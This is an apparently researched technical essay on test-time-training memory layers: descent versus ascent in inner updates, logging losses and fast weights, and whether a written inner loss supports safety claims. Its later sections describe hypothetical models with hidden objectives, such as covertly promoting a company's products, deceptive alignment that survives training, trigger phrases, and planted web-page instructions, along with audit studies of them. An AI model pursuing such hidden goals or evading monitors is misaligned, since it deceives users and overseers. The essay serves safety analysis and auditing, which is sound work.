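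The gradient for W₁ is −vh(k)ᵀ, which does not contain W₁, so both networks compute the same gradient. They step in opposite directions, so their last layers remain negatives of each other. The gradient for Θ does contain W₁, so its sign differs between the two networks. The opposite step directions cancel this difference, and the earlier layers remain identical. When the networks read from memory, the minus sign in P cancels the minus sign in W₁, so their outputs are the same for every text.

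This version of the argument is useful when a nonlinear function follows the value projection, because reversing the sign of the projection matrix then no longer simply reverses the sign of the value. It requires a last layer without an added constant. Reversing the sign of the gradient must also reverse the sign of what the other parts of the update produce. Momentum that starts at zero meets this condition, and so does rescaling the gradient to a fixed length. Hu checked the construction numerically with a nonlinear small model and eleven inner steps, and found no difference between the outputs.

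So for each dot-product layer that meets these conditions and uses gradient descent, another layer uses gradient ascent and computes the same thing. The proposition doesn't guarantee that two separate training runs will find matching networks, but it explains how the two networks could perform equally well, whether or not the layer works as a memory. The ascent experiment therefore doesn't show that the layer stores nothing.

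For the dot-product loss, "minimize" and "maximize" have a definite meaning only once we know the learned weights. If training has reversed the values or the matrix that reads the memory, code that maximizes the loss doesn't show that the layer's memory is moving away from the values people want it to keep.

### Squared error is less forgiving

With squared error, each write also depends on what the memory already contains. Ascent flips both signs in the delta rule:

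Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(I + βkkᵀ) − βvkᵀ

The outer loop can correct the second term by reversing the sign of the value, but the first term now amplifies the content already stored under the key instead of removing part of it.

The table shows what the contract memory returns for the tenant's name with β = 0.5, starting from an empty memory. In the last two rows, the learned values have adapted to ascent.

| Rule | After the first address (0,1) | After the corrected address (1,0) |
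|---|---|---|
| Squared error, descent | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Dot product, descent | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Dot product, ascent with reversed values | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Squared error, ascent with reversed values | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.75) |

After ascent on squared error, the old address has more influence than the correction. Writing the same pair repeatedly brings the entry for the address closer to 1 under descent, but under ascent the entry goes from 0.5 to 1.25 to 2.375 and keeps growing.

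With very short steps, the difference takes much longer to appear. At β = 0.01, ten writes of the same pair bring the entry to 0.096 under descent and 0.105 under ascent, so a network could probably learn to work with either. After a hundred writes, the entry is 0.63 under descent and 1.70 under ascent.

Hu tested how well training can compensate for ascent on plain squared error. In each episode, the program drew a new random prototype for each of eight classes and gave a small network twelve labelled examples with added noise. The network then had to classify one more example. Its fast weights started at zero each time, so it had to learn the new prototypes from the examples.

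Hu trained the network from scratch with each direction for 600 outer steps, using three random seeds. Descent reached an average accuracy of 79.47% and ascent 70.38%, each with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points across seeds. Guessing would give 12.5%, so outer-loop training made even a memory that amplifies its own errors useful, though accuracy remained about nine points lower than with descent.

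This small experiment gives better evidence that minimization matters than the dot-product models do, because a change of sign could not hide the difference between minimizing and maximizing the loss. Hu used the same inner step of 0.35 for both descent and ascent, and it may suit descent better. Shorter steps would amplify old content less and might narrow the gap. The task is also far simpler than language modelling.

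The effect of ascent on the released TTT-Linear layer is harder to predict. The formula in its code implies that normalization makes the squared error behave like a dot product when training begins. While that remains true, reversing the target also reverses the gradient, so training might be able to compensate for ascent by reversing the target. Once the normalization gains become unequal, part of the gradient depends on the memory's own output, and reversing the target does not reverse that part. Hu's small experiment used no such normalization, so it doesn't show how a large TTT-Linear model would perform if it trained with ascent.

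### What a finished language model relies on

Hu also changed the inner updates of released TTT-Linear models without retraining them. To test whether these models rely on correcting errors, Hu split the gradient into two parts. Let y be the small model's normalized output and v′ the target, which is the value minus the key. The gradient at the output of the last matrix, before normalization, is then

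g = J(y − v′) = Jy − Jv′

where J is a matrix that accounts for the normalization and its gains. The part Jy comes from the memory's current prediction, and −Jv′ comes from the target. Without Jy, the layer no longer subtracts its current answer before writing a new one, though J still makes the write depend on the fast weights.

Jy is almost zero when training begins, but not in the trained models. Hu divided the length of Jy by the length of the whole gradient and got averages of 0.265 for TTT-Linear with 760 million parameters, 0.251 for TTT-Linear with 1.3 billion, and 0.318 for TTT-MLP with 760 million. Jy and the rest of the gradient can partly cancel, so these ratios aren't percentages of the update's effect.

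An engineer can't reliably work out the strength of this correction from the learned gains alone, and has to measure it by running the model on text. Hu gives a four-entry example in which the normalized output, before the gains apply, is (1, −1, 1, −1). If the squared gains are (1, 2, 1, 2), the prediction part is zero. If they are (1, 1, 2, 2), it is (−½, ½, ½, −½). Both sets of gains have the same average and spread, but only the second produces a correction for this input.

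For the main test, Hu used *War and Peace*, divided into 49 windows of 2,048 tokens. The fast weights were reset to their starting values before each window, and every version of a model predicted the same 100,303 tokens.

| Change during use | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction part removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
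| Prediction part removed, gradient length restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Fast weights frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient reversed | 2595.69 | 1530.27 |

Reversing the gradient was by far the most harmful change. A perplexity of about 2,600 means the smaller model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2,600 equally likely tokens. Training had fitted the starting weights, the value projections and the later layers to writes in one direction. When Hu reversed the writes without retraining the model, these components kept their old signs, so they did not compensate for the reversal as they do when a model is retrained with ascent. The memory in each of the model's 24 layers therefore sent the rest of the network contributions that pointed the wrong way.

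The model with frozen fast weights did much better than the one with reversed gradients because its memory returned only the general information in its starting weights. But its perplexity was still more than four times the normal level, so these models rely heavily on writing new information to memory as they process text.

Freezing the memory tests whether a test-time-training model depends on the writes, whatever rule produces them. It does not show that the model relies on the loss going down. Freezing the running sum in a linear attention layer would also make that network lose information from earlier tokens, although its code need not contain a loss.

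Removing the prediction part comes closer to testing minimization, because that part lets the layer respond to its own error. This raised perplexity modestly, by about 2.9% in the smaller model and 3.0% in the larger. It also changed the length of each gradient, which might have explained the increase, so Hu ran a version that restored the original length for every token. Perplexity still rose by about 2.8% in both models.

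The test may underestimate how much error correction matters. *War and Peace* is a single text, the models may have seen it in training, and Hu did not insert contradictory facts that would require changes to the memory. The windows were also short for models trained on stretches of about 8,000 tokens. Removing the prediction part did little harm near the start of a window and sometimes helped, but the penalty generally grew further in. Longer texts with changing facts might therefore produce a larger effect. However, Hu did not retrain the models, which might have recovered some of the lost performance.

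### A layer that reaches the minimum

Most TTT layers never reach the minimum of their loss, but von Oswald and colleagues designed MesaNet to find it. Its memory is a single matrix W, and at every token the layer solves for the W that minimizes

Σ ζₛ‖Wkₛ − vₛ‖² + a penalty on large weights

The sum covers all the tokens so far. The factor ζₛ gives older tokens less weight, based on forgetting rates that the network computes from the text. An ordinary TTT layer's loss covers only the current token, so MesaNet differs both in which loss it minimizes and in how completely it minimizes it.

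The layer keeps two running sums, one of value-key products and one of key-key products. These contain everything needed to find the minimum, so the layer doesn't need to store every token. For each query, it then solves a system of linear equations with the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure that improves an approximate solution step by step. The main experiments used 30 steps per query. With zero steps, the layer would be ordinary linear attention with forgetting.

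The layer can minimize its loss exactly without reproducing the latest value. If the two contract addresses have equal weight and the penalty is negligible, the answer is their average, (0.5, 0.5). If the old address has half the weight of the new one, the answer is (0.67, 0.33). The forgetting rate determines how much of the outdated address remains.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They kept the surrounding network and the data order the same and chose the best learning rate for each layer type. The three layers in the table all have learned forgetting rates.

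| Layer | What it does with the squared error | Perplexity | Recall of facts from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | adds values without correcting errors | 10.99 | 39.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | takes one step on the latest token's error | 10.89 | 39.5% |
| MesaNet | minimizes the weighted error over the text so far | 10.83 | 41.8% |

Perplexity falls as the layers minimize the error further, but only by about 1.5% in total. Recall improves more, though only in the last row, and a Transformer with full attention reached 52.3%. Minimizing the loss more completely seems to improve the memory slightly, without closing most of the gap to a model that keeps every token.

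This comparison changes the loss as well as the number of steps, since Gated DeltaNet's loss refers to one token and MesaNet's to many. Von Oswald and colleagues also varied the number of solver steps within MesaNet. Reducing it after training made predictions worse, especially later in the text. This result alone could be explained by another mismatch between how the model was trained and how it was run.

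They therefore trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch using fewer steps. Moderate reductions raised the loss on text slightly, and the increase became substantial at five steps. The slow weights had all of training to adapt to the poorer solution but could not fully make up for it. For MesaNet, then, getting near the minimum of the inner loss has some benefit that training can't easily replace.

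The gain from exact minimization also depends on having the right loss. An earlier version of the layer also found an exact minimum, but it could not train with forgetting rates. At 400 million parameters, its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) higher than the new version's, a far larger gap than the one between MesaNet and the layers that only approximate the minimum. What the loss includes, and for how long, appears to matter more than minimizing it exactly.

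### What "the layer pursues this loss" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model depends on its inner loss if the code computes each update from the gradient of that loss. TTT layers meet this condition by construction, so no experiment is needed to establish it. A layer that does gradient ascent on the loss also meets it.

If "the loss being minimized" means that each write lowers the loss, an engineer has to measure whether it does. Sun and colleagues found that updates lowered the loss on average in the TTT model they measured. In Liu and colleagues' gradient ascent models, the updates raised the loss, yet these models worked as well as the descent models. A layer's updates may therefore lower the loss without its performance depending on that.

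People may instead mean that the network does better when the inner loss is lower. This fits MesaNet fairly well, since getting closer to the minimum helped even after retraining. LaCT is generally different, because extra steps lowered the loss but made finished models worse. Hu's results support a limited version of the claim for TTT-Linear, which relies heavily on its updates but only slightly on the part that corrects errors.

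In everyday language, pursuing a goal also involves adjusting effort to how far away the goal is. A heater on a timer runs for ten minutes every hour, however cold the room is, while a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm enough. Most TTT layers are like the timer because they take a fixed number of steps per token. With squared error, a larger error does produce a larger step, but the layer doesn't check whether the step reduced the error enough.

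MesaNet can work more like the thermostat, by continuing until the remaining error in its equations is below a set tolerance. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this version with a tolerance of 0.0001. It performed as well as the version with 30 steps but needed only about nine on average. The number varied because some equations are harder to solve. In almost every layer, one or two of the parallel memories took more steps as the text grew longer. This is the strongest sense in which any of these layers pursues its loss, though the goal is still an accurate solution to a set of linear equations about keys and values.

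For the dot-product layers, even whether the loss is minimized or maximized depends on learned signs. A safety argument that relies on such a layer minimizing its written loss should therefore work equally well for a layer whose code maximizes it.

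## Watching the loss and the fast weights while the model runs

An engineer can record what the inner loop does while the model processes its input, although a model can work just as well when its inner loss rises as when it falls. The code defines each quantity exactly, so nobody has to search the network for it. A log for one small model could contain six entries per token.

| Entry | What it measures | How it can mislead |
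|---|---|---|
| Loss before the step | how badly the memory's output fits the value | it also grows when the vectors get longer |
| Change in loss across the step | how much the write improved the fit for this key | it leaves out any damage to earlier pairs |
| Size of the gradient | how strongly the token pulls on W | it depends on the length of the key as well as on the error |
| Direction of the update | which stored associations change | with momentum, it includes earlier tokens |
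| Learned step size | how freely the network lets the token write | a large step writes nothing if the gradient is zero |
| Drift, the distance from W to W₀ | how far the memory has moved | very different contents can lie at the same distance |

Sun and colleagues' largest TTT-Linear model has 24 layers with 32 small models each, so a full log would have 768 sets of these entries for every token.

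The contract example shows how much the entries depend on the form of the loss. Suppose that the text later repeats the corrected address.

| | Squared error, step 0.25: gradient size | Squared error: drift afterwards | Dot product, step 0.5: gradient size | Dot product: drift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First address | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Corrected address | 2.24 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
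| Correction repeated | 1.12 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

With squared error, the gradient halves when the text repeats something the memory has partly stored. With the dot product and a linear memory, the gradient is the same size for new, contradictory and repeated information, so an engineer can't use it to tell them apart. Even with squared error, the first address and the correction produce similar numbers, although the first address fills an empty memory and the correction contradicts what is already stored. To distinguish them, the engineer also has to record what the memory returned before the write.

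Some of these records take little extra computation. The simplest form of the fast implementation by Sun and colleagues already calculates each token's error using the weights from the start of its mini-batch. For a linear memory with squared error, the size of the gradient is twice the length of the error times the length of the key, so the full gradient matrix isn't needed. Recording W after every token would be much slower, because the fast version produces W only at the end of each mini-batch, or 128 times in a text of 2,048 tokens. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, computing every intermediate W made training more than five times slower.

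### Loss curves along a text

For their 125-million-parameter network, Sun and colleagues plotted the current token's loss under the starting weights, the weights just before the step and the weights just after it. The difference between the second and third losses shows the effect of one step, and the difference between the first and third shows how much the memory has gained from the whole text so far.

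An engineer needs this comparison because the raw loss can rise when the vectors only grow longer, as it did in the middle layers. If the output is (0, 1) and the value is (0, 2), the squared error is 1. Tripling both vectors raises the error to 9, although the output is still half the value. Dividing the loss by the squared length of the value gives 0.25 in both cases.

The published curves show the loss averaged over all test sequences and smoothed over ten neighbouring positions. Averaging and smoothing are sensible for checking that the inner loop works, but they would hide the rare events that a safety monitor should catch. If the loss at some position were 100 in one text and 1 in each of 999 others, the average would be only about 1.1. A monitor would have to keep the individual values and compare them with what is normal for that layer and kind of text.

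### Surprise in Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses the name "surprise" for the gradient of its memory's loss, which is the squared error between the memory's output for a key and the corresponding value. Behrouz et al. reason that people remember events that violate their expectations, so a memory should change most when the input differs most from what it has seen. The text defines surprise as the gradient with respect to the input, but the update formula uses the gradient with respect to the memory's weights.

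Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* gives the example of the word "cat", which causes little surprise if the memory already expects an animal. The memory's key and value both come from the current token, so the memory isn't predicting the next word, even though the example might suggest it is. An unlikely word can therefore produce a small gradient if the learned value leaves out whatever made the word unlikely. In TTT-E2E, the inner loss does measure how unexpected the next word was.

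Behrouz and colleagues also found a problem with using only the current gradient. After several surprising steps the gradient can become very small, and the memory may then miss important information that follows. *ATLAS* makes a similar criticism: an event may be worth remembering even though its tokens don't stay surprising throughout. *ATLAS* therefore updates its memory on a window of tokens, while Titans adds momentum and forgetting:

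Sₜ = μₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Wₜ = (1 − αₜ)Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here μₜ sets the momentum and αₜ is the fraction of the memory that fades. The network computes μₜ, αₜ and the step size ηₜ from the token.

Momentum and forgetting make the log harder to interpret. Suppose that a token writes (0, 0.5) under the key (1, 0), and that the next token's gradient is zero because the memory already returns the right value for it. If μ is 0.5 and nothing is forgotten, momentum still adds (0, 0.25) under the first token's key. An engineer who logged only the size of the update would wrongly conclude that the second token had written something. Forgetting can also change W when a token writes nothing, so a useful log has to record the gradient, the momentum and the forgetting separately.

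The example also raises a doubt about Behrouz and colleagues' explanation for momentum, which is that it helps the memory keep information that comes after a surprise. In the formula, the carried-over update contains the earlier token's key and value, so it stores more of the surprising token. Later tokens still enter the memory only through their own gradients.

Momentum and forgetting both improve performance. In an ablation, removing momentum raised perplexity from 27.01 to 28.98 and lowered accuracy on a long-text task from 92.7% to 87.1%. Removing forgetting had a slightly larger effect, raising perplexity to 29.04 and lowering accuracy to 85.6%. This is evidence that the update rule is useful, but Behrouz and colleagues did not test whether the tokens with the largest gradients are the ones a person would consider important.

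Large or continuing updates don't necessarily mean that a model is learning anything useful. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the Titans design because no official code was available. In one experiment, they froze the surrounding Transformer and trained only the memory on its key-value loss, using news articles. The model's accuracy at filling in hidden words changed only in the fourth decimal place through 50 passes over the data, then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen key and value projections may not have suited the changing memory.

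The models were small and got only about 5% to 6% of the hidden words right in the main comparison, so the result may not hold for stronger ones. The memory did help when trained together with the rest of the network, raising a ranking score on a film-recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.44. In the frozen model, however, the memory updated a lot but gave almost no benefit, so an operator could not have judged its usefulness from the updates alone.

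### Choosing frames from a video

The best test of whether run-time signals contain useful information is *LongVU-TTT* (Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues, 2026), which places a TTT layer between an image encoder and a language model that answers questions about videos. The layer processes up to 512 frames, from which the system must select 128 to pass to the language model.

The system scores each video frame using two signals rather than the raw size of the updates. The first is the change in the gradient's direction since the previous frame, which ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite direction. The second is the increase in the inner loss since the previous frame, with decreases counted as zero. The system rescales each signal to run from 0 to 1 over the whole video, then combines them with weights of 0.4 for the gradient and 0.6 for the loss. It keeps the highest-scoring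 frames and fills the remaining places with evenly spaced ones.

The comparison below uses the same trained TTT layer and changes only how the system chooses the 128 frames. The scores come from two benchmarks of questions about long videos, and higher is better.

| Method of choosing frames | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.66 | 58.74 |
| Evenly spaced | 70.63 | 59.72 |
| Change in gradient direction | 71.19 | 60.07 |
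| Increase in inner loss | 71.30 | 60.16 |
| Both signals, with evenly spaced frames | 71.80 | 60.40 |

Choosing frames by each signal scored higher than spacing them evenly on both benchmarks, but the best combination gained only 1.17 and 0.68 points, and Ahmed and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs. The LongVideoBench score was even higher, at 61.02, when the layer received only 128 frames and the language model saw all of them. The signals seem to help choose among many frames, but reading more frames and then choosing isn't always better than reading fewer.

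The gradient and loss signals responded to different things. In a video of a lecture in front of academic posters, the gradient signal was high in the early frames, while the camera settled, and then stayed mostly flat. The loss signal peaked throughout the video, when gestures or new poster content appeared. A monitor that recorded only one signal would have missed some of these changes.

Both signals can change for reasons other than a change in the picture. The layer uses a dot-product loss, so a shorter value vector can raise the loss even if the memory's output points in the right direction. If the output is (0, 1), a value of (0, 2) gives a loss of −2 and a value of (0, 1) gives −1. The layer also computes gradients for eight frames at a time with the same weights, then updates them, so a change in the gradient at the start of the next eight may partly reflect the new weights.

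This method can't serve as a live alarm without modification, because it rescales the scores only after processing the whole video. A live monitor would need thresholds set in advance from other videos.

A high score when a frame arrives also doesn't mean that the memory keeps the frame's contents. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by withholding the frames that contained the answer from the language model, so it had to answer from what the TTT layer had carried into the other frames. When the evidence was within a quarter of the video's length from the moment the question concerned, the TTT layer raised the language model's score from 53.18 to 56.42. When the distance was more than three quarters, it raised the score only from 48.31 to 48.66. With the evidence left in, the scores were 61.35 and 53.11. The layer had updated its weights on the withheld frames, but over long distances it kept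 little that the language model could use.

### How far the weights drift

*Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* uses drift to control the memory as well as to describe it. The model reconstructs moving scenes from photographs, and its memory is a version of LaCT that updates once per chunk. After each update, the method pulls the weights part of the way back towards a reference state, called the anchor:

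W_new = W′ − λF(W′ − W\*)

W′ is the memory after the ordinary update, W\* is the anchor, λ sets the overall strength of the correction, and F contains an estimate of each weight's importance. If a weight has moved from its anchor of 1.0 to 1.4 and its λF is 0.25, the correction moves it back to 1.3.

The method estimates each weight's importance from the updates themselves. Roughly, it treats a weight that has recently changed a lot as important and holds it more firmly. It doesn't measure whether changing that weight would affect the final picture, or whether the effect would be harmful.

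The choice of anchor made a large difference. The experiments in the table used a 12-layer model trained on stereo videos, with 32 input pictures divided into four chunks. The training error measures differences between generated and real pictures, so it isn't the inner loss.

| Anchor | Training error (thousandths) | Quality on test scenes (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LaCT) | 2.04 | 26.91 |
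| Weights at the start of the chunk | 1.71 | 26.96 |
| Weights at the start of the sequence | 3.00 | 28.35 |
| Moving average of past weights | 2.28 | 29.92 |

Limiting drift from a moving average improved quality by about 3 decibels, although the model fitted its training scenes slightly less well. An anchor that reset at every chunk hardly helped. If W moves by 0.1 in the same direction in each of ten chunks, the drift from the previous chunk is always 0.1, but the drift from the start reaches 1.0. To detect slow movement, an engineer therefore also has to record the distance from an older reference.

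The pull towards the anchor doesn't guarantee that the weights stay within a fixed distance of it. LaCT's rescaling does impose such a limit, since two sets of weights of the same fixed size can differ by at most twice that size. But a limit on distance doesn't restrict what the weights store. For example, storing (0, 0.5) under the key (1, 0) and storing (0.5, 0) under the key (0, 1) both move an empty memory by 0.5, but the two changes may affect the rest of the network very differently.

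The researchers found the most serious fault in the ordinary LaCT model by varying how widely spaced the input pictures were and comparing the results, not through the inner loss. When the input pictures came from consecutive moments, the model could produce the missing picture by blending its neighbours, without representing the scene in three dimensions. Elastic updates reduced the model's reliance on this shortcut but did not remove it. The models with and without elastic updates have the same dot-product inner loss.

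### Reading what the memory contains

An engineer can't tell from any of these signals what a value represents, because training determines that. If one network's value projection extracts formality and another's extracts anger, their logs can still contain exactly the same numbers.

To find out what the fast weights W represent, researchers need the methods they use on other internal vectors. They can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as anger from W, though a successful probe shows only that the information is present. They can use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks vectors down into a few recurring features that people can try to name. They can also copy the fast weights from one document into the model while it reads another and see how its predictions change, which can show whether the network uses the information.

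Some features of a TTT layer should make this monitoring easier. The engineer knows which weights make up the memory, when they change and how the network reads them. Since the memory is itself a small model, researchers can give it any key, such as the one a tenant's name produced on page 1, and record the output. The projections that produce keys and values stay fixed during use, so changes in them can't make a probe outdated. But the output is still a vector in a learned code, and W is large. In the 1.3-billion-parameter TTT-Linear model, each small model has a 64-by-64 matrix, so one snapshot of all 768 contains about 3.1 million numbers.

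No published study appears to decode the fast weights of a TTT language model in this way. Existing experiments come close. Liu and colleagues plotted keys and queries, Hu measured parts of the gradient, and Ahmed and colleagues tested what the language model could recover from the memory. But none produced a readable account of what a memory contained after the model read a particular document.

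### Compared with an audit for a hidden objective

Auditors of ordinary language models have no inner loss to start from. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors can uncover a model's objective without one. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the systems that rate answers during training. Some of the preferences it attributed to reward models were absurd, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it.

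Three of the four teams found the planted objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to bring out the behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. An experiment with four teams and one objective can't give a reliable success rate, but it suggests that access to the weights and training data matters a great deal.

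*AuditBench* later extended the exercise to 56 models with planted behaviours and used an automated investigator. Some tools that worked well in isolation did not help the investigator find the behaviour, so a signal with the right information may still be of little use to an auditor who can't interpret it.

Suppose that Marks and colleagues had used a network with TTT layers. Training could have given it the same objective by changing the slow weights, without changing the formula for the inner loss. The auditors would have known from the start that each layer fits keys to values, but they would still have had to discover the preference for chocolate. Logs from before and after the additional training might have helped, for instance if tokens in recipes had begun to cause much larger writes. The auditors would then have known which texts and layers to examine first, but no one seems to have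 tested whether TTT logs can be used this way.

The fourth team would not have had the logs either. Recording the inner loss or the fast weights requires access to the running network, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts would have to get the records from the developer.

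## Deciding what the written loss says about safety

An auditor with the code, the weights and the logs can establish exactly what the inner loop of a TTT layer does. Using this as evidence of safety requires an argument that leads from the inner loop to the conduct people worry about. The favourable argument starts with three premises:

1. The inner loop changes only the fast weights W.
2. The inner loss refers only to the small model's output and to projections of the layer's input.
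3. The rule for changing W stays frozen during use.

The conclusion is that the inner loop has no goal about the outside world. This follows only with a fourth premise, which people usually leave unstated:

4. A process has a goal about the outside world only if it selects its changes by their expected effects on that world.

Alignment researchers debated a claim close to the fourth premise when a study reported that small Transformers can learn to imitate gradient descent. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum summary of the study, quotes the commenter davidad, who called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter objected that most of the worry about optimizers applies only if the objective grades outputs by their consequences in the world. The reply was that the definition by Hubinger and colleagues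 has no such requirement, and that if it did, ordinary training would not count as an optimizer either. These positions are compatible. A TTT layer can be an optimizer without having a goal about the world, and the safety argument requires only that it lack such a goal.

### Checking the premises

For a reconstruction layer, the first premise is true by construction. In the layers of Cai and colleagues, the inner gradient also treats the keys, values and step sizes as constants. This matters when the model writes its own text. W influences words that return to the layer as input, so the memory affects its own future training data. A process that accounted for this effect could steer the model towards text that is easy to memorize. The inner gradient has no term for W's effect on later keys and values.

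The outer loop does take later effects into account, because it trains the projections to store what helps later predictions. Each inner step does not, but it follows a rule that training selected for its later effects. In ordinary training on human text, those effects are better predictions of existing text. If a developer then used reinforcement learning on the model's own conversations, with a reward for users' approval, the outer loop could select projections that store whatever helps win approval, and all three premises would still be true.

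The first premise also doesn't limit how much of the model's behaviour W can affect. In the shared memory of Cai and colleagues, a layer near the output can write something that a layer near the input reads in the next chunk. Removing cross-layer reads made their models worse, so the models use these reads. In TTT-E2E, W consists of whole MLPs near the output, and changing only W can considerably change how the model chooses words.

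The second premise describes the reconstruction formula correctly, but the projections could still encode a prediction about the outside world. Suppose a token's vector contains an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the user is to approve of the answer, and the value projection extracts it. The memory returns 0.9 for a key of length one, and the new estimate is 0.2. A step on squared error that closes half the gap lowers the stored number to 0.55. This makes the record of the user's approval more accurate but does nothing to obtain approval. With a dot-product loss and a step of 0.5, the stored number would rise to 1.0. The record would become less accurate, but the update would still only change a number in memory, and any behavior aimed at pleasing the user would have to come from other parts of the network.

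The second premise is false as written for the next-token loss of TTT-E2E, because that loss refers to the probabilities of actual words, which are the model's output. We can replace it with the weaker premise that the loss refers only to how probable the model finds text that is already there. This still supports the conclusion, since the gradient includes no estimate of how a reader will react. But the conclusion is less reassuring, because a model can do harm by imitation. If a prompt contains fifty pages of a fraudster's letters, the inner steps make such letters more probable, even if nothing in the inner loop has a goal about the victims.

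In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP lie between these cases. Their losses refer to vectors from neighbouring positions, so the second premise still holds if its list of inputs is extended to include those vectors. But both methods rewrite part of a pretrained network, so the first premise offers less protection than it does for a small model inside a layer.

The third premise holds for both kinds of loss. A user can fill the memory but can't edit the formula or the projections. In a stack of layers, though, a higher layer's targets can change with what the memory below it contains, even while its rule stays the same. The premise also depends on the operator, who could resume outer-loop training on users' conversations at any time.

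So the argument succeeds for a reconstruction layer. The layer's inner loop has no goal about the outside world, in the ordinary sense of "goal" that the fourth premise is meant to capture.

### Two networks with the same loss

Users deal with the whole model, and the conclusion about the inner loop would apply to it only if the model could have no goals except those of its inner loops. To test this, imagine two networks with the same code. Network A has had ordinary training. Network B has also been trained to pursue a hidden objective of recommending one company's products whenever it can do so without arousing suspicion.

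| What an auditor compares | Do A and B differ? |
|---|---|
| Formula of the inner loss | no |
| Inner optimizer and its schedule | no |
| Slow weights | yes |
| Log of the inner loss on the same text | possibly not |
| Answers to questions about history | possibly not |
| Answers to requests for product advice | yes, at least some of the time |

The formula can't help an auditor tell the networks apart. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a network is of type B. Both types always contain the same formula, so the suspicion should still be 10% after reading it. A pattern in the slow weights could be more useful. If it occurred in 60% of networks with hidden objectives and 20% of ordinary ones, finding it would raise the suspicion to 25%.

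Even a complete log of the inner loop may not distinguish the two networks. Suppose that the extra training changed only the last MLP of network B, which comes after the last TTT layer. For any given text, every TTT layer then receives the same vectors in both networks, so the keys, values, updates and losses are identical at every token, and only the predicted words differ. The logs would diverge once the networks wrote different answers, but only because the layers would then be reading different text.

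A next-token inner loss is more informative in this case. If the company's name appears in the text, and network B gives it a probability of 40% where network A gives it 10%, the loss at that word is 0.92 for B and 2.30 for A. An auditor who had network A for comparison might notice the difference. But the same comparison works for any language model whose probabilities are available, so the inner loop adds little to what the auditor can learn.

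Hu proved that, under certain conditions, a layer that minimizes a dot-product loss and a layer that maximizes it can produce identical outputs. Two networks can therefore behave the same even if their written losses are opposite. This is the reverse of the two-network test, which concerns networks that share a written loss but can behave differently.

The usual reasons for concern about learned objectives also apply to network B. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, points out that a learned optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction. A network with TTT layers is such a model. The book also describes deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own objective understands that it is in training and behaves as if it were aligned, so that training leaves the objective unchanged. If network B became deceptively aligned,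 its inner losses would still be written exactly as they are now.

However, the test compares only networks that share a loss, so it can't show whether networks with TTT layers are less likely to develop hidden objectives than networks without them.

### The hiding place it rules out

A defender of the favourable argument could accept all this and reply that the written loss at least rules out one possible location for a hidden goal. Researchers who found a gradient-based optimizer inside an ordinary Transformer would have to work out what it was optimizing. In a TTT layer, they already know the formula the optimizer minimizes, so they can spend their time on the rest of the network.

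This is a real advantage, but it covers only the process that writes to memory. The content that the layer writes can still include a goal. Suppose a user asks a model to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. A TTT layer may store that request, and later layers may retrieve it hundreds of tokens afterward and choose words that serve it. The fast weights would then contain a goal about the outside world, although the inner loss never refers to one. The same could happen with a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. In both cases, the reconstruction loss measures only how well the layer stores pairs of vectors.

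The written loss doesn't cover the process that reads the memory either. A network that waited for a particular phrase before acting on a hidden objective would need to remember whether the phrase had occurred, and a TTT layer that minimized its loss well would help it do so. Better memory helps a network do whatever its slow weights make it do, and the written loss doesn't influence what that is.

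The ruled-out part is also small, since the largest TTT-Linear network has roughly 400 parameters for every fast weight. Counting weights is a crude way to judge where a goal could form, but it gives some idea of how much an auditor still has to search.

### Hard-coded optimization

The written optimizer might help indirectly, by making it less useful for the network to learn another one. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019 under the name "hard-coded optimization", where people supply the optimization algorithm and the learned part of the system supplies only the objective. They reason that the more optimization the explicit algorithm does, the less the network has to do implicitly. Their example is a hard-coded tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves in a game.

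Their simple model of why training would produce a learned optimizer at all makes the proposal easier to assess. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of options still in play. Training has P bits to spend, and the network will face N different situations that each need their own policy. Training can spend everything on ready-made responses, or spend f(x) bits on building an optimizer into the network that contributes x bits in every situation. The total for each situation is:

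(P − f(x))/N + x

Let P be 1,000, and suppose that building an optimizer uses 200 of it and adds 10 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits from ready-made responses alone, but only 80 + 10 = 90 with the learned optimizer. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the optimizer and 8 + 10 = 18 with it. Varied tasks therefore favour learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

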